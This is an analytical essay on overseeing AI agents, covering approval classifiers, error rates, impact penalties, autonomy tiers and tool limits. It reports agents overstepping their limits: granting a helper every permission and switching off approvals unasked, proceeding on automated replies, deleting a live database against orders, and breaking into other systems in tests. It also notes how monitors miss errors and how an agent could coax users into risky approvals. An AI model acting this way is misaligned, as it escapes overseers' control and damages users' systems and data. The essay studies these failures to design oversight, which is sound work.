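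A developer can have the system refuse a few actions even when the user consents to them. By August 2026 auto mode had a category of "hard denies", which the classifier is supposed to refuse whatever the user has said. According to Anthropic, it includes sending code or passwords to an outside service, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants to publish the code has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That inconvenience is reasonable for an action that few people need often, but a company could hardly impose it for every deletion.

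A permission form stating what the agent may delete, where, and until when would also help, because it would leave the classifier little to interpret. But people give agents loose instructions to save time, and filling in the form might take longer than deleting the old branches by hand.

### How common irreversible actions are

How much these error rates matter depends on how often agents do something consequential. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the best available estimate. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and had Claude classify each one.

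Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For instance, it might count a customer's text as human involvement when the text is only material the agent is sorting. The figures may also miss some involvement, because a company may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

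People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users also approve more actions automatically, and they may take on more of the complex tasks.

Whether an action can be reversed does not determine how consequential it is. An agent cannot unsend a thank-you note, but the note does no harm. If it sets the wrong price on a shop's website, it can restore the old one in a minute, but 200 customers may already have bought at the wrong price. The 0.8% share of irreversible actions is therefore only a rough guide to how many actions deserve a check.

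The figure for irreversible actions is a share of tool calls, not of tasks. If every task took 40 calls and the irreversible ones were spread at random, about 27% of tasks would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that edits code may send none. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and tasks with many small steps count for more in it.

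A more basic limitation is that Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation, because it could not reliably link calls from the same session. The three steps that prepared the bank-details fraud would count as three harmless calls, so the survey cannot show how often harmless calls add up to something serious. A classifier with access to the whole session can do better, and OpenAI has described moving its own safety controls from single actions to whole sequences.

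### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

Combining the survey with the classifier's error rates gives a rough idea of what a company might experience. Suppose its agents take 1,000 actions, made up of 992 harmless ones and eight irreversible ones that the classifier should stop.

With both stages, the classifier misses about 1.4 of the eight actions it should stop (17%) and stops about four of the 992 harmless ones (0.4%). With the first stage alone, it misses about 0.5 but stops about 84 harmless actions.

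| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions let through | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Irreversible actions stopped | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 84 | 4 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 8% | 63% |

Relying on the first stage alone would catch fewer than one additional irreversible action and stop 80 more harmless ones, or about 97 false alarms for each extra catch. If an employee reviewed each false alarm at the €2 assumed for the office assistant, an extra catch would cost about €190. The company might pay that to protect a customer database, but not to prevent a badly worded email.

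The calculation also assumes that the employee notices the dangerous action among the harmless ones. If employees caught the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 13.6%, they would stop only about one of the 7.5 irreversible actions that reached them. A company that chooses the more cautious setting would do better to let the software block actions automatically.

Auto mode blocks actions automatically, but it hands control back to the user after 20 blocks. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a long session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%. The lower rate could let an agent finish an overnight job that the higher rate would interrupt.

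The example combines datasets that do not quite match. Anthropic measured the miss rate on overreaching actions by its own staff's agents, many of them used for programming, while the 0.8% refers to irreversible actions by many kinds of agents built by other companies. Users may also have asked for an irreversible action. If they had requested six of the eight, the classifier should stop only the other two. With both stages, it would miss about 0.3 of them, and fewer than a third of its stops would be justified.

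Even so, a high miss rate and a very low false-alarm rate can produce similar numbers of mistakes. Those numbers also grow with use, and over a million actions the classifier would let through about 1,400 irreversible actions.

### Agents that ask for confirmation

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask the user. It often has information that a separate classifier lacks, such as whether it found a job number in the cluster's records or guessed it. Asking early can save work, because the user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has written 500 lines of code.

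Claude Code already stops itself fairly often. Anthropic reports that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to seek approval before an action.

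The 11% is a share of the agent's stops, so it doesn't measure how many consequential actions the agent took without asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

OpenAI's written "confirmation policy" tells a model when it must get the user's approval, for example before it makes a purchase or sends certain messages. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, compares models with and without the policy in realistic workplace programs. The testers deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but every task had a safe solution.

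| Share of tests with the unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, but made little difference to Astra. It helped most with transactions, probably in part because an agent can easily tell that the policy covers a purchase, while recognising a leak requires knowing who can read a shared file.

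These figures measure bad outcomes, not how often the agents asked. An agent that requested approval for every click could score zero on all four rows and still be useless. To judge the policy, a company would also need to know the number of unnecessary questions, because each one adds to approval fatigue.

The same card does give one figure for how often Astra asked permission, from simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Asking permission does little good if the agent treats any reply as approval. The tasks were difficult and unusual, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an office assistant would behave.

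OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given Codex, using simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct by Astra in 34 of them, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the company's chat, code and task systems and switched off approval for individual actions. The helper would then never have stopped to ask for approval, so Astra's decision to set it up this way without asking mattered more than any single step.

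A company that relies on its agent to ask also has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in programming tasks, and the trend then reversed with Astra. The figures for Astra are no longer the latest, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

The agent's judgement is most useful when combined with a separate classifier that makes different mistakes. Suppose an agent fails to ask about 20% of overreaching actions and a classifier misses 17%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 3.4%. But if both misread the same vague instructions, the combined miss rate could be as high as 17%, no better than the classifier alone. Some overlap seems likely, because the classifier's main weakness is judging consent and agents overreach partly by reading instructions too generously.

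### Measuring impact with a formula

Lists and classifiers require someone to describe harmful actions in advance. Impact measures are meant to avoid this by calculating how much an action would change what is possible afterwards. Breaking a vase or deleting an archive closes off many options, so a general measure might detect the damage without a specific rule for either.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed one such measure. The designer gives the agent its real task and a set of auxiliary goals, meaning other things someone might later want it to achieve. The agent then loses points for any action that changes how well it could achieve those goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the adjusted score of an action *a* in a situation *s* as:

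Score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Scale(*s*)

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over all auxiliary goals *i* of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

*R* is the action's value for the real task. *Qᵢ* is the best result the agent could still achieve for auxiliary goal *i* after the action, with later rewards counting for less. The baseline action, *a*₀, is usually to do nothing. *Scale* adjusts for the units the designer chose for the goals, and can be the sum of the *Qᵢ* values under the baseline. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

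Suppose the office assistant has to free storage space and can delete old invoices, move them to an archive, or do nothing. The auxiliary goals are to answer an auditor's question and to chase an unpaid bill. With invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| | Do nothing | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the real task | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Best result for the auditor's question | 10 | 9 | 2 |
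| Best result for the unpaid bill | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Penalty ÷ scale of 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score if λ = 1 | 0 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Score if λ = 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Score if λ = 100 | 0 | −2 | −80 |

The assistant deletes the invoices if λ is below 2.5, archives them if λ is between 2.5 and 80, and does nothing if λ is above 80. Choosing λ therefore means choosing a significance threshold, and the formula doesn't specify how to set it.

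The penalty applies to gains in the assistant's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. For example, it would apply if the assistant gave itself administrator rights, because these could make many goals easier to achieve. Relative reachability, an earlier measure, penalises an agent only for losing the ability to bring about situations it could have reached under the baseline.

### The choice of baseline

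Measuring change requires a baseline, and the obvious choices lead to odd behaviour. One is the situation when the agent started. Suppose the office manager plans to shred the oldest invoices tonight. The shredding is a loss compared with that baseline, so the assistant could reduce its penalty by hiding the invoices from the manager.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, studied this incentive to interfere with other people's irreversible actions. Their method rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, but excludes any task that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default course of action, such as doing nothing. Since the manager would have shredded the invoices regardless, the assistant gets no reward for saving them. The method avoided interference in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds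 made of squares.

Another possible baseline is the situation that would exist if the agent had never acted, but this can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* describes an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for this deviation as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can collect the reward and then dispose of the vase to reduce the penalty.

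The paper therefore makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at each step, which it calls the "stepwise inaction" baseline. The agent receives one penalty for its effect on the vase and has no reason to break it later. But this can discourage an agent from correcting a mistake. If the assistant has wrongly scheduled an email to every customer, the email will go out if it does nothing, so cancelling it counts as a change and may be penalised.

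How the formula measures the change also matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested several measures with all three baselines. The simplest measure checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline situation. With every baseline, it did not account for the size of the damage. Once a task has required one irreversible step, the agent has incurred the full penalty, and destroying ten more things adds nothing to it. A company that uses only a yes-or-no label for reversibility has the same problem, since an email to one customer and an email to all of them get the same label.

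### The choice of goals

The formula penalizes only damage that affects the auxiliary goals. If the designer had chosen sorting incoming mail and booking meetings as the goals, deleting the old invoices would have affected neither. The penalty would have been zero, and the assistant would have deleted the invoices at any value of λ.

Designers may not have to choose the auxiliary goals very carefully. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents behaved conservatively and still completed their tasks even when the researchers generated these goals at random. Large mistakes tend to interfere with many goals, so a random selection is likely to include some that a large mistake would affect. However, random goals can cover everything in a simple simulated world, while an office assistant's goals can cover only what its designers represented in the software,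 which is unlikely to include a colleague's half-finished plan.

The formula also measures what the agent can achieve rather than what other people can. Suppose the assistant removes a colleague's access to a shared folder. The assistant can still read and edit every file, so the penalty may be zero even though the colleague can no longer work. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out this limitation and describes alternatives that consider other people. One rewards the agent for preserving a person's "empowerment", which is roughly how much that person can influence what happens next. To use it, the agent would need a good estimate of what the colleague can do and might want to do.

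### Adjusting the threshold from experience

Calculating the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal may be feasible in a gridworld, but it is hardly practical for an agent with access to email and a bank account. Overman and Bayati replace those calculations with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple rules. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or referring the matter to a person. The penalty is the difference between the two scores, summed over all the overseers.

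They also adjust λ automatically after each action:

λ (next) = λ (now) + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the last action caused, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the company will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 2%, an action that causes the maximum harm raises λ by 0.98 × η, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.02 × η. Offsetting one maximally harmful action takes 49 harmless ones, so the system settles at no more than about one such harmful action in 50. In tests on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records unethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations, to rates close to the targets, while preserving the agent's reward.

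A company can thus choose a tolerable rate of harm, which means more to most managers than a value of λ. But the method adjusts λ based only on harm that someone observes. In a game, the software records every violation immediately, whereas the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. During that time, the method would have counted the tip as harmless and lowered λ slightly.

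The guarantee also requires the cautious alternative to be safe. Leaving old invoices where they are is safe, but if the assistant has to pay the rent by midnight and λ has become so high that it always does nothing, the company will miss the payment.

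## Tiered-autonomy proposals for advanced agents

Many recent proposals use autonomy tiers to set how much freedom an agent should have for each kind of action. An autonomy tier is a class of actions or systems with a fixed amount of freedom to act without a person. The office assistant's payment rule has two tiers, because the assistant may file email on its own but an employee must approve payments. Proposals for more advanced agents, which plan and carry out long tasks largely unsupervised, mostly use three to five tiers.

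Some proposals assign one autonomy tier to a whole system. Others assign a tier to each kind of action, so the same agent can read invoices on its own but needs approval to pay them.

### Proposals that rank systems

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents on five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

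| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work; the agent suggests searches or summarises a source on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action |
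| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so the model and its tools are the same at every level. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. If the developer later gave the agent access to a database, the certificate would need renewing.

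Testers would find an agent's level by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then giving it a little more help each round until it reached a required success rate. The least help it needed would determine its level. But this procedure partly measures competence. A careless agent might fail alone and succeed with help, and so receive a lower level even if nothing stopped it from acting alone after deployment.

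Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, combine scores for a system's autonomy, capability and domain with a fourth for its declared purpose and safety record. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or modify its own deployment. They estimate capability from the computing power used in training, benchmark results and tests for dangerous abilities. The domain score is higher for uses such as defence and critical infrastructure.

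The highest of these scores sets the tier, so strong results on one cannot offset danger on another. The three tiers, called learning, exploration and frontier, determine who may use a system. Anyone could use a learning-tier system, but only vetted organisations could use a frontier-tier one, under recorded conditions. The tiers do not determine what an agent may do alone, so a bank that passed the vetting would still have to decide whether its agent may send a payment by itself.

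*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that companies build themselves. The company scores up to twelve properties from 1 to 3, including reversibility and the harm that could accumulate, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. This avoids a weakness of Canada's questionnaire, in which low scores can offset a high one, but it also puts very different agents in the same tier. An agent that can only issue €20 refunds would probably score 3 for its authority to carry out transactions, and so would one that manages a company's entire cash reserve.

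### Proposals that rank actions

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, ranks the separate actions of agents that write, defend and test software. The scheme has five criteria:

- consequence, or how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- reversibility
- time pressure, which is high if the decision cannot wait for a competent person to review it
- verifiability, or whether something independent of the agent can check the result
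- exposure to adversaries, which is high if an attacker can influence the agent's information, or if the action changes a model or a safeguard

A table then gives the most freedom an action may have. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Most freedom allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Easy to undo, minor, easy to verify and little exposed to adversaries | Removing duplicate security alerts |
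| Autonomy within preset limits | Too urgent for review, and easy to undo or verify; or only one condition for full autonomy is missing | Blocking a source of suspicious traffic until the block expires |
| Approval of each action | Serious or hard to undo, with enough time for review | Adding code that controls logins |
| Advice only | Hard to verify, and either serious or exposed to adversaries | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
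| Always a human decision | Changes to the requirements or preset limits, replacing a model, accepting the remaining risk | Switching off a safeguard |

Some actions fit two rows. Merging login code that nobody can independently verify would fit both the approval row and the advice-only row, and the stricter one seems the sensible choice. Ghanem lets each organisation define "low" and "high", but requires a named person to record the definitions and answer for them.

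Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, combine both approaches. A profile gives the deployed agent one autonomy tier and lists the kinds of action it may and may not take. It also records the business setting and the controls around the agent. There are twelve action classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse:

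| Classes | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| 1 Read; 2 Analyse | Nothing to reverse |
| 3 Draft for a person; 4 Recommend or route | Fully reversible |
| 5 Write internal records; 6 Commit internally, for example by closing a case | Reversible, or partly so |
| 7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse |
| 8 Make a bounded transaction, such as a trade that someone can still cancel | Partly reversible |
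| 9 Move funds; 10 File with a regulator | Irreversible |
| 11 Change permissions or infrastructure; 12 Create or instruct other agents | Can amplify other risks |

The tiers run from T0 to T4. At T0, the agent can only make suggestions. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or a specified danger arises. At T4, it acts within enforced limits without approval.

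Hsu and colleagues classify an agent as T3 rather than T2 if the company's logs show that employees approve everything by reflex, even if the company has switched on an approval screen. The Amsterdam judges similarly looked beyond Uber's written procedure for evidence of what its reviewers had done.

Singapore's official guidance is less formulaic. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), issued by IMDA, the country's digital-industry regulator, advises organisations to require approval at "significant checkpoints". These include high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median) and anything the user has asked to be consulted about. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For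 Agentic AI*.

IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, applied tiers to its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

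Dayos treats a password reset as minor and fully reversible, and someone audits a sample of such requests every two weeks. That is reasonable if the employee made the request. If an attacker made it, resetting the password again would not undo two weeks of the attacker reading the employee's email. Someone applying Ghanem's criterion of exposure to adversaries would consider that possibility, but someone asking only Dayos's three questions might not.

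### One invoice agent under two schemes

Suppose a retailer has an agent that reconciles supplier invoices with orders and delivery records. If a batch of goods turns out to be faulty, the agent may refund the customers who bought them. Neither Ghanem nor Hsu and colleagues discuss this agent, so the classifications below are interpretations of their rules.

| Action | Ghanem's five criteria | Financial-services profile |
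|---|---|---|
| Compare an invoice with an order | Autonomy within preset limits | Class 2, analyse |
| Refund a customer €40 at once | Approval of each action | Class 9, move funds |
| Refund €40 after a 24-hour hold | Autonomy within preset limits | Arguably class 8, bounded transaction |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Advice only | Class 5, write internal records |
| Accept price differences of 5% instead of 1% | Always a human decision | Weaker control, which can void the profile |

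Comparing an invoice is a minor task that is easy to redo and easy for ordinary software to verify. But the supplier writes the invoice and might manipulate it, so the task doesn't meet one of the conditions for full autonomy. The agent can work alone within preset limits while someone audits a sample of its work.

An immediate refund needs approval because the retailer can't easily recover the money and has time to review the request. The amount doesn't matter, since Ghanem requires approval for anything that is either serious or hard to undo. If the agent had only a customer's email as evidence, it could only recommend the refund, because the refund would be both hard to verify and exposed to fraud.

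The retailer could instead hold each refund for 24 hours, while a separate program checks it against the sales record and cancels it if they do not match. The refund would then be easy to undo, and only its exposure to adversaries would prevent full autonomy. The delay would move the refund to a tier with more autonomy, even though the customer still receives €40.

The profile and the five criteria differ most on changes to a supplier's bank details. The profile treats such a change as an update to an internal record, which is reversible and ranks well below moving funds. But a change of this kind made the earlier €15,000 invoice fraud possible. Under the five criteria, a person has to make the change because it is exposed to adversaries and hard to verify without phoning the supplier. The profile would give the same protection if the retailer thought to prohibit changes to payment data.

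The profile is a better test of whether employees actually review refunds before approving them. At T2, an employee must see the specific account and amount before approving a refund. If the log showed 300 approvals at two seconds each and no rejections, the retailer could no longer claim T2.

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts actions into four tiers by stakes and reversibility, and it also requires approval for refunds by default. Yet one of its examples is a shop assistant that issues refunds up to a small limit without approval. A company that adopts a simple list of actions will probably add such limits too, and will then have to choose the amount.

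### Which legal difficulties remain

The proposals face the same six difficulties as laws on automated decisions. No proposal fully solves any of the six, but those that rank actions reduce more of the difficulties than the others do.

| Difficulty | Five user roles | Access tiers | Five criteria | Financial profile | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | Repeats | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Repeats |
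| Choice of unit | Repeats | Repeats | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Self-classification | Reduces | Reduces | Repeats | Reduces | Repeats |
| Accumulation | Repeats | Repeats | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Change during execution | Repeats | Repeats | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Weak review | Repeats | Not covered | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

An agent at Level 4 of Feng and colleagues' five user roles asks before taking consequential actions, but they list how it would recognise such actions as an open question. People can still disagree about how to apply a more specific word, such as "irreversible". IMDA gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a public office whose agent emails incoming documents to the responsible department, and classifies those emails as reversible because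 the recipients can correct a mistake. Both classifications are defensible, but they would put such emails in different tiers.

Bahidika offers some evidence on how consistently people classify. Three annotators had labelled past AI incidents by autonomy and harm, and Bahidika derived a tier from each set of labels. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but the annotators knew what harm had followed, which a company classifying an action in advance does not.

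Ranking actions rather than agents allows a €40 refund and an invoice comparison to get different labels even if one agent does both. Ranking actions is harder when agents split a task, because one can retrieve the data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues therefore assess the group by what its members can do together.

**Self-classification.** Certificates would have outsiders make the judgement, though a certifier that developers choose and pay might face the same pressure as New York's hiring auditors. Toh and Jain prefer public bodies for this role. The financial profile has three levels of evidence: the company describes its agent, tests it, or has an independent assessor test it. A bank that only describes its agent is still classifying its own system. Ghanem's named person must be independent of the team that builds the agent, but may work for the same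 company.

Bahidika uses the term "tier laundering" for low-tier actions that add up to something that belongs in a higher tier. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords and then send its contents out in 25 small messages. Bahidika proposes counting sensitive reads, changes and external messages over a recent period, and requiring approval once a total gets too high or the sequence matches a known pattern. Bahidika has not tested this detector, and it would recognise only the patterns that someone had described.

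A certificate needs renewing when the developer adds a tool, but stays valid when the agent abandons its plan halfway through a task. Singapore's guidance handles that case better, with a default refusal of any new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy. The agent then could not switch to a public website after a failed upload. But it would also stop at many harmless actions that no policy covers.

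To guard against weak review, Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and wants companies to test reviewers by planting errors. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject actions and how quickly they respond. Those figures are easier to collect but are ambiguous in the same way as overturn rates.

### What software can do that a law cannot

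Reviewing a decision later cannot always undo its harm. If a court orders a bank to reconsider a loan, the applicant may already have lost the flat. Software can sometimes prevent such irreversible harm through what Safin and Balta call write staging. The agent first creates a draft or pending record, which takes effect only after a separate step, so discarding a wrong draft leaves the real record unchanged.

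Backups can also protect data when an agent ignores instructions. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which a programming agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. The data survived because the platform had saved a snapshot. The platform's operator then made the separation of test and live data automatic, so that safety depended less on whether the agent followed instructions.

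Spending caps come closest to fully solving a legal difficulty. IMDA describes a data-privacy company, Terminal 3, whose agent runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation with a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware enforces the ceiling, so the total cannot exceed it however many small payments the agent makes. But if the usual payroll were €500,000 and the ceiling €520,000, the ceiling alone would not stop a €15,000 payment to the wrong person.

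An action that is safe in a sandbox can be dangerous on a live system. Ghanem would let an agent attack an isolated copy of a system within preset limits, but would require approval for each attack on the live one. The copy must actually be isolated, which was not the case in the tests where Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

Full logs would have helped in several of the legal disputes. Loan applicants in Germany struggled to prove that a score had caused a refusal, and Uber could not show what its reviewers had done. A company can make an agent's software log every tool call, every approval and the information on the reviewer's screen. But the log helps applicants only if the law gives them or a regulator access to it. Someone also has to read it, and the log of the false murder tip did not help the Philadelphia police for 72 days.

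### What greater capability makes harder

A more capable agent can carry out longer plans, which give it more chances to make a small mistake that causes harm. Suppose each step has a 0.05% chance of a harmful mistake that goes undetected, and that the mistakes are independent. A 40-step task then has about a 2% chance of at least one, while a 2,000-step task has a 63% chance.

Better agents should also make fewer mistakes per step. If the rate fell to 0.005%, the chance of at least one mistake in the long task would be about 10%, a large improvement but still nearly five times the risk of the original short task. A person who could read a plan of 40 steps is unlikely to read one of 2,000, so the agent will have to summarise it.

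The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before anyone reacts. If the invoice agent misread a price list and issued 600 wrong refunds an hour at €40 each, the retailer would lose €24,000 an hour, or €48,000 if a supervisor took two hours to notice. An hourly cap of €2,000 would limit the two-hour loss to €4,000, but it would also delay genuine refunds on busy days.

Reviewers also come to depend more on the agent's account of its work. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language when it asks for approval. In an example that IMDA reproduces, it describes a command as a database backup that leaves the original unchanged. This helps users who can't read the command, but they can't tell whether the explanation is wrong. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does.

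An agent with aims of its own could exploit a user's reliance on it for information. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that such an agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Companies can reduce the danger by getting the important facts from sources other than the agent. For a refund, the payment system could supply the amount and the recipient, and the sales database could supply the original price. This is much harder for a 2,000-step software project, where the main question is whether the design makes sense.

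A second AI model could check the account, but it may make the same mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = *P*(escape) ÷ (*P*(error) × *P*(miss))

*P*(escape) is the share of all the agent's outputs that are wrong and get past the checker. *P*(error) is the agent's error rate, and *P*(miss) is the checker's miss rate on errors from other sources. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, ρ is 1.

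Suppose 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and the checker misses 10% of the errors employees plant. The retailer would expect 0.2% of refunds to be wrong and unnoticed. If the checker misses 40% of the agent's own errors, the true figure is 0.8% and ρ is 4. Using a model from another company may not help enough, because many models are trained on the same public data. Ghanem also cites research finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

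An ordinary program that compares the refund with the sales record does not have those blind spots. But it can only apply the rule someone gave it, so it would approve every refund based on a wrong price in the sales record.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

An alternative approach is to restrict what an agent can perceive and affect, rather than judge how significant each action is. Safin and Balta call this scope "agency" and separate it from autonomy. Their five levels of agency range from a model that only works with the text it receives to one that can make final changes, such as payments. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page can run unattended, because it cannot alter any official record.

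The strongest argument for this approach is that the limits hold even when the agent is mistaken or under an attacker's influence. Safin and Balta recommend building the limits into the tool itself. A refund tool could send money only to the customer's original card, and no more than the purchase price. Even if the agent misread an email or invented a reason, the tool would reject any other recipient. This protection would not depend on someone classifying the request while the agent was working or on a tired employee noticing a problem. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to written instructions.

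Someone still has to judge the consequences of giving an agent each tool, but they can do this once, without time pressure, and test the result. Restricting tools helps less when the useful part of the job is itself consequential. An agent that refunds customers needs access to money, and even a restricted tool would let it refund 500 people who had kept perfectly good products. Reading can also do harm if the agent has access to medical files and can send messages.

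Limits on what an agent can access work best as the first measure because they remove actions the agent never needs. Reviewers then have fewer requests to approve, and each one is more likely to deserve their attention.

### Not building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and three co-authors argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. In Safin and Balta's summary, the risks to people rise with autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems that keep meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

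Their position has an advantage over every tier scheme because it does not depend on thousands of companies classifying their agents honestly and competently. It also accounts for how approval rules erode. Ghanem describes people moving from approving each action to monitoring a stream of actions, and then to reading a summary afterwards. When an agent can finish the work in seconds but a person takes ten minutes to approve it, a manager under pressure will be tempted to remove the approval step. That temptation does not arise if developers never build agents that can run without people. Society would give up the extra saving from removing the last human step, which may be small compared with an irreversible disaster.

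It is hard to define "fully autonomous", since a developer could add a single approval button and call the agent semi-autonomous. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. A ban on fully autonomous agents would then encourage the same token human involvement that courts have had to identify in Article 22 cases.

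Some narrow systems also work well without people. In the final of a 2025 US government competition, which forbade human help, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Card-fraud systems must accept or decline a payment within milliseconds. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed agent with tested limits and no human approver may be safer than one whose human fallback is unreliable.

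These examples weaken the case for a complete ban, but they all involve limited tasks. They offer little support for giving autonomy to an agent that can choose its own methods, make final changes across many systems and keep working for weeks. The burden of proof should lie with the developer of such an agent, since nobody has shown that the available checks would stop a serious mistake in time.

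### Supervising by intervening

In a third approach, people set limits in advance, watch the agent's work, stop it when something looks wrong and audit a sample afterwards, but they do not have to approve each step. Ghanem's second row, autonomy within preset limits, requires this kind of oversight.

Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving every action, because people pay less attention when they have to approve so many. Suppose the invoice agent issues 10,000 refunds in a year and 100 are wrong. If tired employees approve each refund and catch 5% of the errors, as the testers did late in long sessions of Anthropic's experiment, they stop five. Suppose an auditor instead examines a random 1,000 refunds, of which about 10 are wrong. If the auditor catches 60% of those errors, the audit finds about six and requires reading only a tenth as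 many refunds.

The auditor may also discover that all six wrong refunds came from the same outdated price list, and can then search for the other 94. An employee who sees one refund at a time is less likely to notice the pattern.

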